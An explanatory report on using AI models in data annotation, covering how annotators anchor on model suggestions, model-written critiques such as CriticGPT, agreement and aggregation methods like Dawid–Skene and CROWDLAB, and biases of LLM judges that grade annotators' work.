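Much of the pattern is explained by how subjective the task is. An annotator who is unsure whether an excerpt is about "trust, rapport and relationships" has no obvious reason to reject a plausible suggestion. In a preliminary test, Schroeder and colleagues found low to medium agreement among people labeling the same conversations, so GPT-4 had a lot of room to influence them. Meta's unassisted annotators already matched the auditors on 96% of answers, which left little to change.

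The quality of the suggestions also matters. Meta's model was trained on people's labels for the same task, so probably fewer of its mistakes came from misapplying the guidelines. In the conversation study, GPT-4 had only written instructions and often applied a label differently from the annotators. On "Health Education & Support", its F1 score against unassisted people was just 0.20. The suggestions in the video study needed a lot of editing but still saved time.

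Expertise helps with some errors more than others. Someone who understands emissions accounting could have caught many of the definitional mistakes that Beck and colleagues' annotators missed. For the policy experts, however, several topics could reasonably fit a paragraph, and knowing the subject didn't settle which to choose. Suggestions also narrowed the list of topics they started from. In an earlier stage of the study, two experts who saw GPT-4's list settled on 12 topics, while two who worked without it produced 27. Five topics in the final list, including "Policing & Surveillance", had no equivalent in GPT-4's. These numbers are rough because there were only four experts, but the direction was the same for every document.

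There is less evidence about pay. Beck and colleagues offered half their annotators a chance to win a £0.75 bonus on top of a £1.95 fee, and it made no clear difference. Only the most accurate 10% would receive it, so for an average annotator it was worth about 8 pence. This result is little help in choosing between hourly pay and pay per item, which none of these trials compared. Pay per item probably rewards quick acceptance, as a flat rate per word does in translation.

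### Why agreement rises even when the suggestion is wrong

Companies often treat inter-annotator agreement as a sign of quality, reasoning that people who work separately are unlikely to give the same answer unless it is right. That reasoning fails when all the annotators see the same suggestion, because their answers are no longer independent.

Take a difficult yes-or-no question that 60% of annotators answer correctly on their own. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

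0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52

Now suppose the tool shows everyone the same suggestion, half the annotators accept it without thinking, and the rest decide as before. The table shows what happens, including the chance that a majority vote of five annotators is correct:

| Suggestion | One annotator is right | Two annotators agree | Majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 52% | 68% |
| Correct | 80% | 68% | 94% |
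| Wrong | 30% | 58% | 16% |

Agreement among annotators rises whether the suggestion is right or wrong. When the suggestion is wrong, accuracy halves, and majority voting lowers it further. Voting works by canceling out annotators' separate mistakes, so it can't remove a mistake that most of them copied from the same suggestion.

On easy questions, a wrong suggestion can lower agreement instead of raising it. If 90% of annotators would be right on their own, two of them agree 82% of the time. A wrong suggestion that half of them accept lowers this to about 51%, because the group splits into those who noticed the error and those who didn't, so disagreement can serve as a warning. Wrong suggestions create the most false reassurance on ambiguous items, where a company is most likely to rely on agreement.

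Correcting for chance doesn't remove the agreement that comes from annotators seeing the same suggestion. The usual measure, Cohen's kappa, subtracts only the agreement that would occur if each annotator used the labels at their normal rates but at random. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, asked six analysts to assign topics to school improvement plans. Their average kappa was 0.57 when they worked alone and 0.71 when they saw a model's suggestions, while their agreement with the model rose from 55% to 73%. A vendor that scores annotators by their agreement with one another would count this as better work, but the figures don't show whether the topics were more accurate.

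### Showing a critique instead of an answer

A critique identifies a possible fault and leaves the annotator to choose the rating. It is easier to check than a suggested rating, such as 2 out of 7, because it gives the annotator a specific claim to look up. In one OpenAI experiment, a deliberately misleading summary stated that soldiers had taken a girl's mother away. The model's critique corrected this to her father, which an annotator could confirm in the story.

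In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to list the faults in summaries of long texts. Some annotators worked alone, while others also saw up to eight model-written critiques and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted annotators listed about 50% more faults in about the same time. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted.

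Annotators who adopted so many critiques unchanged may have been accepting false ones. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a planted flaw and then judge the annotators' critiques of them. Annotators found the planted flaw 45% of the time with assistance and 27% without. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones. Assistance therefore helped annotators find real flaws and hardly changed the share of false critiques.

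The benefit is less certain for preference data. Saunders and colleagues first showed critiques to people who were comparing answers, and treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the correct choice. Critiques made annotators faster, but model-written ones improved accuracy only slightly, within the margin of error. Critiques written by people improved it significantly. Finding more faults in an answer doesn't necessarily change which answer wins, especially if many of the faults are minor, as most of the extra ones in the summary experiment were.

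Two years later, OpenAI tried critiques on code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find bugs in ChatGPT's answers. Contractors, who typically had five years of Python experience, spent about 50 minutes on each review. In the assisted version, the review form already contained CriticGPT's comments. The contractors often kept these comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own.

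Reviews that people wrote with CriticGPT's help covered the serious problems more fully than reviews people wrote alone. They also contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's own reviews, though more than the unassisted ones. Human review helped mainly by removing some of the model's false claims, and didn't make the reviews more complete than CriticGPT's own.

OpenAI ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a second annotator read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the second annotator said the problem substantially lowered the rating. When second annotators reviewed "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. The rate was higher with CriticGPT because it selected answers that were more likely to have problems and showed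 annotators where to look.

A rating that someone gives after reading a critique is an assisted label, even if the model never proposed a rating. Critiques can also push ratings in one direction. In the summary experiment, the average score for model-written summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when annotators saw critiques. Real faults justified some of that drop, but a tool that shows only criticism doesn't remind annotators what an answer does well. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics could introduce consistent new biases into labels, but they didn't test this by training a chatbot on the assisted ratings.

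### Attempts to reduce anchoring

The available evidence suggests that warning people, the simplest remedy, does little. In a third condition of Akter and colleagues' study, analysts saw suggestions and were told to be skeptical of them because of anchoring. Their agreement with the model was 71%, compared with 73% without the warning, and their kappa was 0.69 instead of 0.71. They also worked fastest in this condition, at 90 words per minute compared with 71 without the warning, but they completed it last, so practice may explain the speed. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, telling annotators that suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the large shift either.

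Another option is to choose annotators who are less inclined to trust AI. Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their annotators a week before the task and found that those with negative views of AI and automation were more accurate because they accepted fewer wrong suggestions, though they also rejected more correct ones. Suspicion helped in that experiment because more than half the suggestions were wrong. The same people might do worse than average with a model that is usually right.

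Companies can also change the interface so that disagreeing takes no more effort than agreeing. They can leave the boxes empty, but Schroeder and colleagues' annotators followed text suggestions nearly as often as highlighted ones. Letting people reject a suggestion without typing a correction helped Beck and colleagues' annotators catch more errors, but they also raised more false alarms, and someone else would have to supply the corrections. Schroeder and colleagues propose showing confidence levels or several alternatives, but didn't test either. Meta showed confidence scores to everyone in its assisted group, so their separate effect can't be measured from its trial.

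The most direct solution is to have people answer first. Duolingo reveals a model's output only after annotators have made an initial judgement. In the project that Gao and colleagues describe, one annotator per language labeled about 3,000 sentences across 11 languages. A senior expert then reviewed a random selection of labels and some that differed from a model's. The annotator's label stood unless there was clear evidence of a mistake. Having people answer first keeps one of the main benefits of suggestions, because the model's output can still reveal something a person missed. In one case, the model flagged the Italian for "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which annotators had not marked as coming from a vegetarian speaker.

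When annotators answer before seeing the model's suggestion, most of the time savings are lost. In the earlier example, labeling an item from scratch took 60 seconds, and correcting a suggestion took an average of 35. If an annotator answers first and then spends another 20 seconds on the 3 items in 10 where the model disagrees, the average is 66 seconds. Duolingo cut about two weeks of work to three hours, but it did so by having models label new sentences with the refined guidelines.

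The method doesn't remove all of the model's influence either. Duolingo's annotators made their first judgements without seeing the model's answer, but they followed guidelines that experts had written using patterns GPT-4o found in earlier labels. Gao and colleagues don't compare this process with one that shows suggestions first, so they can't say how much anchoring it prevents.

Unlike ordinary pre-labeling, storing annotators' answers from both before and after they see the model's output lets a company use the first answers as an independent answer key and measure how often annotators changed their minds. If experts check a sample of those changes, the company can also learn whether the model's output led annotators to fix mistakes or make them.

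## Scoring annotators by agreement with one another and with models

A company that stores annotators' first answers can measure how much a model influences them, but it must still decide whose answers to trust. It can compare each annotator with known answers, other annotators or a model. If it uses a model, the model also affects whose labels are kept.

### Gold items

A gold item is an item with a known answer that the company mixes into ordinary work, and an annotator's score is the share of gold items they get right. The score is imprecise if it is based on only a few items. Someone who gets 18 out of 20 right scores 90%, but the 95% confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 68% to 99%. With 180 right out of 200, it runs from about 85% to 94%. Answering those 200 items adds no new labels to the dataset, because the company already had the answers.

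Gold items, which have known answers, tend to leave out ambiguous cases because clear ones are easier to establish answers for. They are also assisted labels if an expert wrote the answer key by correcting a model's suggestions. In that case, an annotator loses points for correctly labeling an item where the expert missed the model's error.

### Agreement corrected for chance

Without an answer key, a company can give the same items to several annotators and see how often they agree. Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

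kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who decide whether comments are questions, each labeling 90% correctly with independent mistakes, agree on 82% of them. If half the comments are questions, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.64. If only 5% are questions, each annotator answers "no" 86% of the time, so chance agreement rises to 76% and kappa falls to 0.25, even though the annotators are just as accurate.

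*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) describes this problem and several others. Two people who always give the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions agree perfectly. Shared mistakes on difficult items also raise agreement, to a lesser degree. In one project to mark names in text, agreement was higher because annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-identify names. When two annotators disagree, kappa doesn't show which of them is better.

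### The Dawid–Skene model

A method from medical statistics scores annotators individually without an answer key. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for patient records, where doctors may record different answers and the true one is unknown. Each annotator has a table of error rates, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible true label. If the tables were known, the probability of a true label would follow from the answers:

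P(true label is k) ∝ share of items whose true label is k × product, over annotators, of P(their answer if the true label is k)

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", so dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities. If the true labels were known, counting would be enough to fill in the tables. Since neither the labels nor the tables are known, the algorithm alternates between estimating one and the other.

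Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara each decide whether 100 comments are meaningful questions:

| Ana | Ben | Cara | Comments | Majority | Chance of "yes" after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 15 | yes | 97% |
| yes | yes | no | 1 | yes | 67% |
| yes | no | yes | 2 | yes | 32% |
| no | yes | yes | 2 | yes | 32% |
| yes | no | no | 8 | no | 2% |
| no | yes | no | 8 | no | 2% |
| no | no | yes | 40 | no | 1% |
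| no | no | no | 24 | no | under 1% |

One round goes like this:

1. The algorithm takes the majority vote as a provisional truth, which gives 20 questions and 80 other comments.
2. It fills in the tables. Ana and Ben each said "yes" to 90% of the questions and 10% of the other comments. Cara said "yes" to 95% of the questions but also to 50% of the other comments.
3. It recalculates the probability for each comment. When Ana and Cara say "yes" and Ben says "no", the figure for "yes" is 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.0171, and the figure for "no" is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.0360. The chance of "yes" is 0.0171 ÷ 0.0531, or 32%.
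4. It fills in the tables again, using these probabilities instead of the votes. The estimated number of questions falls from 20 to about 17, and Cara's rate of false "yes" answers rises from 50% to 52%.

The algorithm repeats steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing much. In this round, it already overrules the majority on four comments because Cara says "yes" so readily that her "yes" is weak evidence.

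Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to crowdsourced labels for the meanings of words, with up to 25 labels per sentence. The model gave most sentences a label with near certainty, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly. The crowdsourced labels cost less than half as much as labels produced by the conventional method.

That certainty depends on annotators' answers being independent once the true label is fixed, which *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) identifies as the key assumption. If Ana and Ben both copied the same chatbot, they would always agree. The algorithm would count each as confirming the other and lower Cara's score whenever she contradicted them.

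The Dawid-Skene method is still in commercial use. The data-labeling company Toloka provides a version in its software library, and Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* documents the two alternating steps. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to two language models as annotators and uses 400 human gold labels to set the starting estimates. The gold labels tie the process to human judgement, but when both models make the same mistake, the method still counts it as two separate votes.

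### Adding a classifier's vote

Several labels per item are expensive, so many items have only one, and there is nothing to compare it with. Goh, Tkachenko and Mueller (2022), in *CROWDLAB*, fill the gap with a classifier. The three work at Cleanlab, a company that makes tools for finding errors in data. Their method trains a classifier on the dataset's own labels and has it predict each item after training only on others. It then takes a weighted average:

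P(label) = (model's weight × model's probability + sum of each annotator's weight × probability) ÷ sum of all weights

An annotator's vote doesn't count as certain. If annotators typically match the majority 90% of the time, a "no" counts as 90% "no" and 10% "yes". The weights depend on each voter's error rate, which for annotators means disagreement with one another and for the model means disagreement with the majority:

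weight = 1 − error rate ÷ error rate of always guessing the most common label

The model's weight is also multiplied by the square root of the average number of labels per item. Suppose the model has a final weight of 1 and each annotator has a weight of 0.5. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 90% and a single annotator says "no", the weighted average is 63% "yes", so the final label is "yes". If three annotators say "no", the average drops to 42% and the final label is "no".

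CROWDLAB scores annotators on how often their answers match the final labels and on how probable those answers are under a weighted average of the annotators' labels and a classifier's predictions. When only one person has labeled an item, only the classifier's prediction can differ from their answer.

Goh and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs labeled by 511 people, deliberately including the least accurate annotators. They took the 100 majority labels that each method rated least reliable and calculated how many times more errors these contained than a random 100 would. Dawid–Skene scored 13 to 15, depending on the test run, and CROWDLAB 18 to 21. The classifier's probabilities alone scored slightly higher, at 19 to 22, though CROWDLAB was best overall. Adding the classifier to Dawid–Skene as one more annotator lowered its score to between 9 and 12, probably because the classifier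 had learned from the same people's majority votes, so Dawid–Skene counted some of their mistakes twice.

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that looks for label errors without a record of who gave each label. It uses predictions from a model that hasn't trained on the item being checked. Each label's threshold is the average probability the model gives that label among items that carry it. The method flags an item when the probability of a different label reaches that label's threshold. If two other labels reach their thresholds, it picks the more probable one.

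Separate thresholds correct for a model that is more confident about some labels than others. If the threshold is 0.6 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", a comment labeled "no" is flagged when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.65, but a comment labeled "yes" isn't flagged when the model gives "no" 0.8, because the model often gives "no" a probability that high.

The method assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. It allows for leopards being mislabeled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but it treats a blurred photograph of a leopard as no more likely to be mislabeled than a clear one. Some of the labels it flags are also correct. In ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues estimate that 645 pictures of missiles carry the label "projectile", which is less specific but true. On another set of photographs, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*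 (2021) reports that the flagged errors didn't match the ones people recognized.

If another person reviews a flagged item without seeing the model's preferred label, the new label is still unassisted. Northcutt and colleagues' standard procedure instead removes flagged items before training, which leaves a dataset of human labels without those to which the model assigned low probability.

### When agreement with a model tracks accuracy

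The simplest way to use a model is to score each annotator by how often they agree with it. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question and the model is right 85% of the time. Compare three annotators:

| Annotator | Accuracy | Agreement with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone, with errors independent of the model's | 95% | 81.5% |
| Copies the model | 85% | 100% |
| Repeats all the model's errors and adds 5% of their own | 80% | 95% |

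The most accurate annotator ranks last. They agree with the model 81.5% of the time, when both are right (0.95 × 0.85 = 80.75%) or both are wrong (0.05 × 0.15 = 0.75%), and lose points whenever they catch one of its errors. A vendor that dismissed people who agreed with the model less than 90% of the time would lose this annotator and keep the other two.

On yes-or-no questions, agreement always follows this formula:

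agreement = 1 − annotator's error rate − model's error rate + 2 × share of items both get wrong

The model's error rate is the same for everyone, so agreement ranks annotators correctly only if shared errors don't vary enough to upset the order. When everyone's errors are independent of the model's, they don't, and the formula becomes:

agreement = (1 − m) + (2m − 1) × a

Here m is the model's accuracy and a is the annotator's. When m is 85%, agreement rises 7 points for every 10-point rise in the annotator's accuracy, but when m is 50%, agreement stays the same however accurate the annotator is.

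A perfect annotator would agree with a model that is 85% accurate only 85% of the time. Agreement well above the model's accuracy therefore suggests that the annotator and the model make some of the same errors. The annotator may be copying the model's labels, but it's also possible that both mislabel the same difficult items or that the model learned from the annotator's earlier labels.

Annotators also need items of comparable difficulty, since those who get harder items will agree with the model less, and they need enough items, for the same reason as with gold items. Pre-labeling usually breaks the independence condition. If a company shows annotators a model's suggestions and then scores them against the same model, it is largely measuring how often they accept those suggestions.

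### Language models as the reference

High agreement between people and a language model can be a good sign. Six people labeled 1,150 documents for *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of categorized web pages, and each agreed more with two language models than with the other people. This would happen if the models were more accurate than the people. If all errors are independent, two people who are each right 80% of the time agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions, while either would agree with a 90% accurate model on 74%. But the models could also have been reproducing a common human mistake, which the agreement figures can't rule out.

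In *Auto-Features*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026) used a model to screen annotators. At the car-sales site Autotrader UK, students matched phrases in advertisements to a list of each car's features. A Gemini model then did the same 5,440 tasks, and the researchers scored 44 annotator identities against its answers. They had decided in advance to flag anyone who scored poorly against both the model and other people. Only 108 tasks had answers from two people, so the rule flagged nobody.

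The researchers then removed the two identities whose answers agreed least with the model's, with kappas of 0.03 over 6 tasks and 0.23 over 24. A manual review confirmed that both had misunderstood the task. One had matched "Alarm" to a power socket and a leather-trimmed steering wheel. The model therefore helped to find gross errors, and people made the final decision. But the researchers replaced the 30 removed answers with the model's, so the part of the dataset they call "human-gold" contains some generated labels. The other answers in it are model-assisted, because an earlier Gemini model had helped to rank the options the students saw.

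*SSA-COMET* (2025), a project on translation into African languages, used a model's scores to help choose its training data. It compared individual evaluators' ratings with model-generated ones and kept the closer-matching evaluator's ratings for Igbo and Zulu. A model is probably less reliable in these languages, which have little training data, so a disagreement is more likely to be due to model error.

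A language model can also be a poor standard for scoring expert annotators. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites a comparison of 11 models on 20 tasks in which the models' answers correlated more with non-experts' answers than with experts'. Newer models may do better, but a vendor that pays doctors to annotate would want to check this before scoring them against a model.

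Some models also use a rating scale differently from people. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a model used only three of the five labels across 50 judgements, while one human annotator used four and the other used all five. The researchers replaced the model with a person. If annotators had been scored by agreement with that model, they would have lost points whenever they correctly used either of the two labels the model didn't use.

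Using several models may not solve these problems. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) points out that models can agree without being independent. It recommends choosing a reference that matches the judgement the labels should represent, such as an expert's or a particular group's.

Meta's platform tracks annotators' performance with quality scores, which can come from a model. Wang and colleagues cite research in which adding GPT-4's labels to crowd workers' labels improved accuracy, so a model's labels can be useful as extra votes without being the standard for scoring people.

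### Agreement beyond what a model explains

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) give annotators credit for agreeing with one another only to the extent that a model's answers can't explain their agreement.

Their method groups questions by the model's answer. Within a group, an annotator gains a point when their answer to a question matches a colleague's answer to the same question, and loses a point when it matches the colleague's answer to a different one. In the group where the model answered "yes", an annotator who copies the model always says "yes", so they match the colleague equally often on the same question and on different ones, and their average score is zero. Two people who read the questions will agree more often on the same question than on different ones, including when they both reject the model's answer.

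The researchers tested this on real datasets, replacing some annotators with simulated ones that copied, clicked at random or nearly always chose the most common label. They measured how often a real annotator scored higher than a simulated one, where 50% is no better than guessing. On 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, their method reached 85%, compared with 65% for plain agreement and 68% for Dawid–Skene. Both alternatives got worse as the number of copiers rose. On comments labeled for toxicity, their method reached 91%, compared with 60% for plain agreement and 85% for Dawid–Skene.

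The method works best when the company's model is the one the copiers used, because a different model explains less of their agreement. It can also miss someone who forms a judgement and then blends it with a model's answer. It gives no credit for correct answers that the model explains equally well, so it measures what people contribute beyond the model rather than how accurate they are.

### When there is no single right answer

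Preference data often has no correct answer for an expert to check. Suppose 70% of careful people would prefer response A. A careful annotator and a careful expert agree on such an item 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). An annotator who guesses at random on one item in five agrees with the expert almost as often, 56.4% of the time.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how many items an expert would have to inspect to tell careful annotators from careless ones. On three of four preference datasets, even an ideal test needed about 100 to 500 items per annotator. They note that a company that could afford this many inspections could have the experts label the data instead.

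One proposal is to give annotators some of the same items twice. If careful annotators repeat their choice 95% of the time and guesses match half the time, someone who guesses on one item in five will repeat 86% of their choices. That 9-point gap is much easier to detect than the 1.6-point gap in agreement with the expert, and holding an unusual opinion doesn't lower the score. However, the calculation assumes that careless annotators choose at random. Someone who always picks the longer response, or copies a model that gives stable answers, would look perfectly consistent.

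*ARTICLE* (2024) also favors consistency over agreement for subjective tasks. It warns that treating disagreement with the majority as a sign of poor work can silence minority views and create "annotation echo chambers". For example, an annotator who calls a comment offensive when four others don't may have misread it, or may belong to the group it insults.

Disagreement also depends on how a company asks the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of chatbot answers, once by rating each answer and once by choosing between the two. Students' choices matched their own ratings 60% of the time, about as often as they matched another student's choices (59%). Few pairs caused strong disagreement in both formats. Language models agreed with one another more than the students did, but their labels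 correlated only moderately with the students' preferences. If models had replaced the students, the data would therefore have looked more reliable but only partly reflected the students' preferences.

Removing disagreements also raises measured agreement. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the pairs with the largest disagreements, about 13% of the total, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72 although nobody had changed an answer. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for NVIDIA's preference data, calculated after a filter that keeps the three closest ratings for each item.

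An alternative to majority voting is to keep every annotator's answer and train on the split. If three of five people prefer response A, majority voting records a win for A, and training keeps pushing A's reward score further ahead of B's. With all five votes, the training target is a 60% chance that A is preferred, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.4 points in the reward model's formula. This gives users who prefer response B some influence on the chatbot.

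A 60–40 split can come from two groups with different values or from one group that finds the choice difficult. To tell which, a company has to record who gave each answer. Dsouza and Kovatchev describe a 2024 method that uses patterns in annotators' answers to learn separate reward models for users with different preferences, and that outperformed earlier approaches by 10% to 25%. The method needs the dissenting answers, which will be missing if the company has already removed annotators who disagreed too often.

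## Reviewing submitted work with a language model

An LLM judge grades each submission separately, whereas an annotator's score builds up over many items. The judge's grades determine whether an answer enters the dataset or goes back for rework.

### How the judge grades an answer

Wang and colleagues publish the prompts behind Meta's judge. Each prompt gives the model the role of a quality auditor and defines each grade for a single criterion, such as tone. Because a rubric can have more than ten criteria, Meta runs the model once per criterion and combines the grades with its weighted formula.

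In one example, a user asks how often the plant in a photograph needs watering. The annotator described the plant's leaves and flowers at length and warned against overwatering, but never said how often to water it. The answer also named the wrong species of milkweed, although the photo's caption gave the right one. Meta's rubric has three grades, "Insufficient" (1), "Minimum" (2) and "Good" (3). A researcher gave the answer "Minimum" for grammar and tone, and "Insufficient" for following instructions and for comprehensiveness. If the four criteria count equally, the score is:

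S = 0.25 × (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 50%

In its explanations, the judge rates the answer "Good" on all four criteria, which would make the score 100%. The published table repeats the researcher's grades in the judge's column, apparently by mistake, since Meta presents the case as total disagreement. With a threshold of 70%, the researcher would return this answer and the judge would send it to training.

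Under this formula, an answer with the lowest grade on every criterion still scores 33%, and one with the lowest grade on a single criterion and "Good" on the rest scores 83%. A company that wants to block answers that ignore the question therefore needs a minimum grade for relevance as well as a minimum total score.

Meta's other formula subtracts a penalty for each error. The matching prompt covers only whether the answer contains any error of a given type, so five false claims would lower the score no more than one would, unless the company also asked for a count.

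The published prompts include the photo's caption but not the photo. For a question about the size of a cactus, the caption was "astro background flower image", so a judge can't check that the plant is a cactus. Small changes in wording also affect a judge's performance. Meta reports that better definitions of criteria and errors raised the judge's precision by 11% and its recall by 6%.

### Meta's trial

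Meta tested a judge based on Llama 3 70B on 397 answers to questions about images. Seventeen researchers reviewed its grades on four criteria and agreed with all four grades for 79.55% of the answers. Agreement was about 92% on grammar and on following instructions, 89% on tone and 83% on comprehensiveness. The trial left out accuracy, which is a separate criterion in Meta's rubric.

The researchers saw each of the judge's grades first, marked whether they agreed, and supplied their own grade only if they didn't. Their grades are therefore assisted labels, and anchoring could have raised the agreement rate. Meta also told them to consider only the grade, not the explanation, but annotators rely on the explanation when they have to redo an answer.

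High agreement is easy to reach because most of the answers were good. Even on comprehensiveness, where the judge was strictest, it graded about 90% of answers "Good", and the researchers gave that grade slightly less often. If they gave it to 85% of answers, a program that graded every answer "Good" would have agreed with them 85% of the time on this criterion, slightly more often than the judge did.

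Many researchers nevertheless complained that the judge was too harsh. Both findings can be true if the judge scored some answers too low and others too high. Meta suggests letting each project adjust the harshness, because a lenient judge lets bad answers into training and an overly harsh one could demotivate annotators.

### Why agreement can hide missed errors

For a judge that screens submissions, precision is the share of rejected answers that are really bad, and recall is the share of bad answers that it rejects. Suppose annotators submit 1,000 answers and experts consider 100 of them bad:

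| Judge | Bad answers rejected | Good answers rejected | Agreement with experts | Precision | Recall | Bad share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90% | – | 0% | 10% |
| Lenient | 40 | 40 | 90% | 50% | 40% | 6.5% |
| Strict | 80 | 120 | 86% | 40% | 80% | 2.5% |

The strict judge has the lowest agreement but catches twice as many bad answers as the lenient one. It also sends back 120 good answers. Redoing them would take 12 hours at six minutes each, roughly the time Meta's annotators needed to write an answer without a draft.

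*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests whether models can recognize unsound research proposals. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B accepted nearly every proposal, correctly identifying 100% of those that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. A more aggressive prompt raised the share of unsound proposals it identified to 55.6% but lowered the share of sound ones to 74.4%.

If only 10% of proposals were unsound, the standard prompt would match the experts' judgments 90.5% of the time and the aggressive one 72.5%. A company that chose the prompt with the higher match rate would pick the standard one, which misses 19 out of 20 unsound proposals. The aggressive prompt also has a serious drawback, since about four in five of the proposals it rejected would be sound.

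Auditors can estimate a judge's precision by checking the answers it rejected, but to estimate its recall they also have to read a random sample of the answers it accepted. A sample of 200 answers accepted by the lenient judge in the table would contain about 13 bad ones.

### Long answers and familiar wording

Language models used as judges often favor longer answers. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), all five of the 2026 models did so. Another well-known bias, preferring an answer because of its position in a pair, had almost disappeared. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging image-and-text tasks often preferred a wordier answer to a shorter one with the same meaning.

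*Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that Llama and two Gemini models favored longer answers regardless of content. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o penalized filler but still rewarded more complete answers. Before using a model to grade submitted work, a company could pad some good answers with empty sentences and check whether their grades rise.

Length bias is a particular problem when annotators work from drafts. Working from drafts led Meta's annotators to write longer answers, which sometimes included invented details. A judge that rewards length could grade those answers above shorter, more accurate ones.

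A judge may also favor its own writing, a bias called self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labeling a text as the judge's own or as another's can bias the result in either direction. Meta used Llama models both to write the drafts and to judge the submissions, and its prompts label the draft "model_response" and the submission "annotator_response". If the judge preferred Llama's wording, annotators who kept most of a draft would pass more easily than those who started from scratch. Meta didn't test for this in its trial.

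The evidence for self-preference is mixed. *MM-JudgeBias* found that judges tended to give their own answers higher scores, but this could also happen if those answers were better. *Judging the Judges* found that when judges favored a family of models, it wasn't consistently their own. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tried to reduce self-preference by changing the style of responses and the data used in post-training. A draft model and a judge from the same company are likely to share a response style and post-training data, so using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution.

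Adding a second judge may catch fewer errors than expected. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites research on rubric-based grading that examined the most confident mistakes of a judge called Jev. In those cases, about 96% of the verdicts from other language models repeated the same wrong answer. Two judges that agree can therefore provide little more assurance than one, as with annotators who copy the same suggestion.

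### Expert work that a judge can't assess well

A reviewer can check grammar from the text alone, but reviewing a research plan requires predicting whether it will work. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could do this for AI safety research by having them identify which of two proposals a researcher preferred. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

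The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert. Guessing would give 50%, and nearly all the other models scored too close to that to rule out chance. The margin of error is about 10 percentage points for each model, so the test provides little evidence about which models are better.

These cases were also unusually clear, because Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which the researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. Ordinary submissions would include less clear cases.

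A language model that reviews annotators' work usually sees one submission at a time. When Fable 5 scored proposals individually, its scores ordered pairs correctly 58% of the time. The figure fell to 46% when the model used less computation for reasoning, which matters to a company that wants to review thousands of submissions cheaply.

Models gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite scoring instructions not to focus on this. When two proposals addressed the same question, how well they answered it seemed to drive 42% of the models' decisions. Removing the question from the prompt raised accuracy by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points, so position bias may persist on hard judgements even though newer models have largely lost it on easier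 ones.

Human experts aren't an easy replacement for model review. They agreed with one another's preferences only 53% of the time before discussion, and 68% of the time after discussion for preferences they held with strong confidence. A single expert's verdict would therefore be a weak basis for rejecting someone's work, and paying several experts to discuss every submission would remove much of the saving from automatic review.

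Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents, but Baig and colleagues found that both performed near chance at judging proposals. A vendor therefore can't assume that a model can review doctors' or engineers' work just because it performs well on their tasks.

### What annotators learn from rejections

Annotators can use the judge's explanations to improve a poor answer, but they also learn from them what passes. If longer answers keep passing, annotators have a reason to write longer answers whether or not readers benefit. There is little direct evidence on how far annotators adapt to LLM judges.

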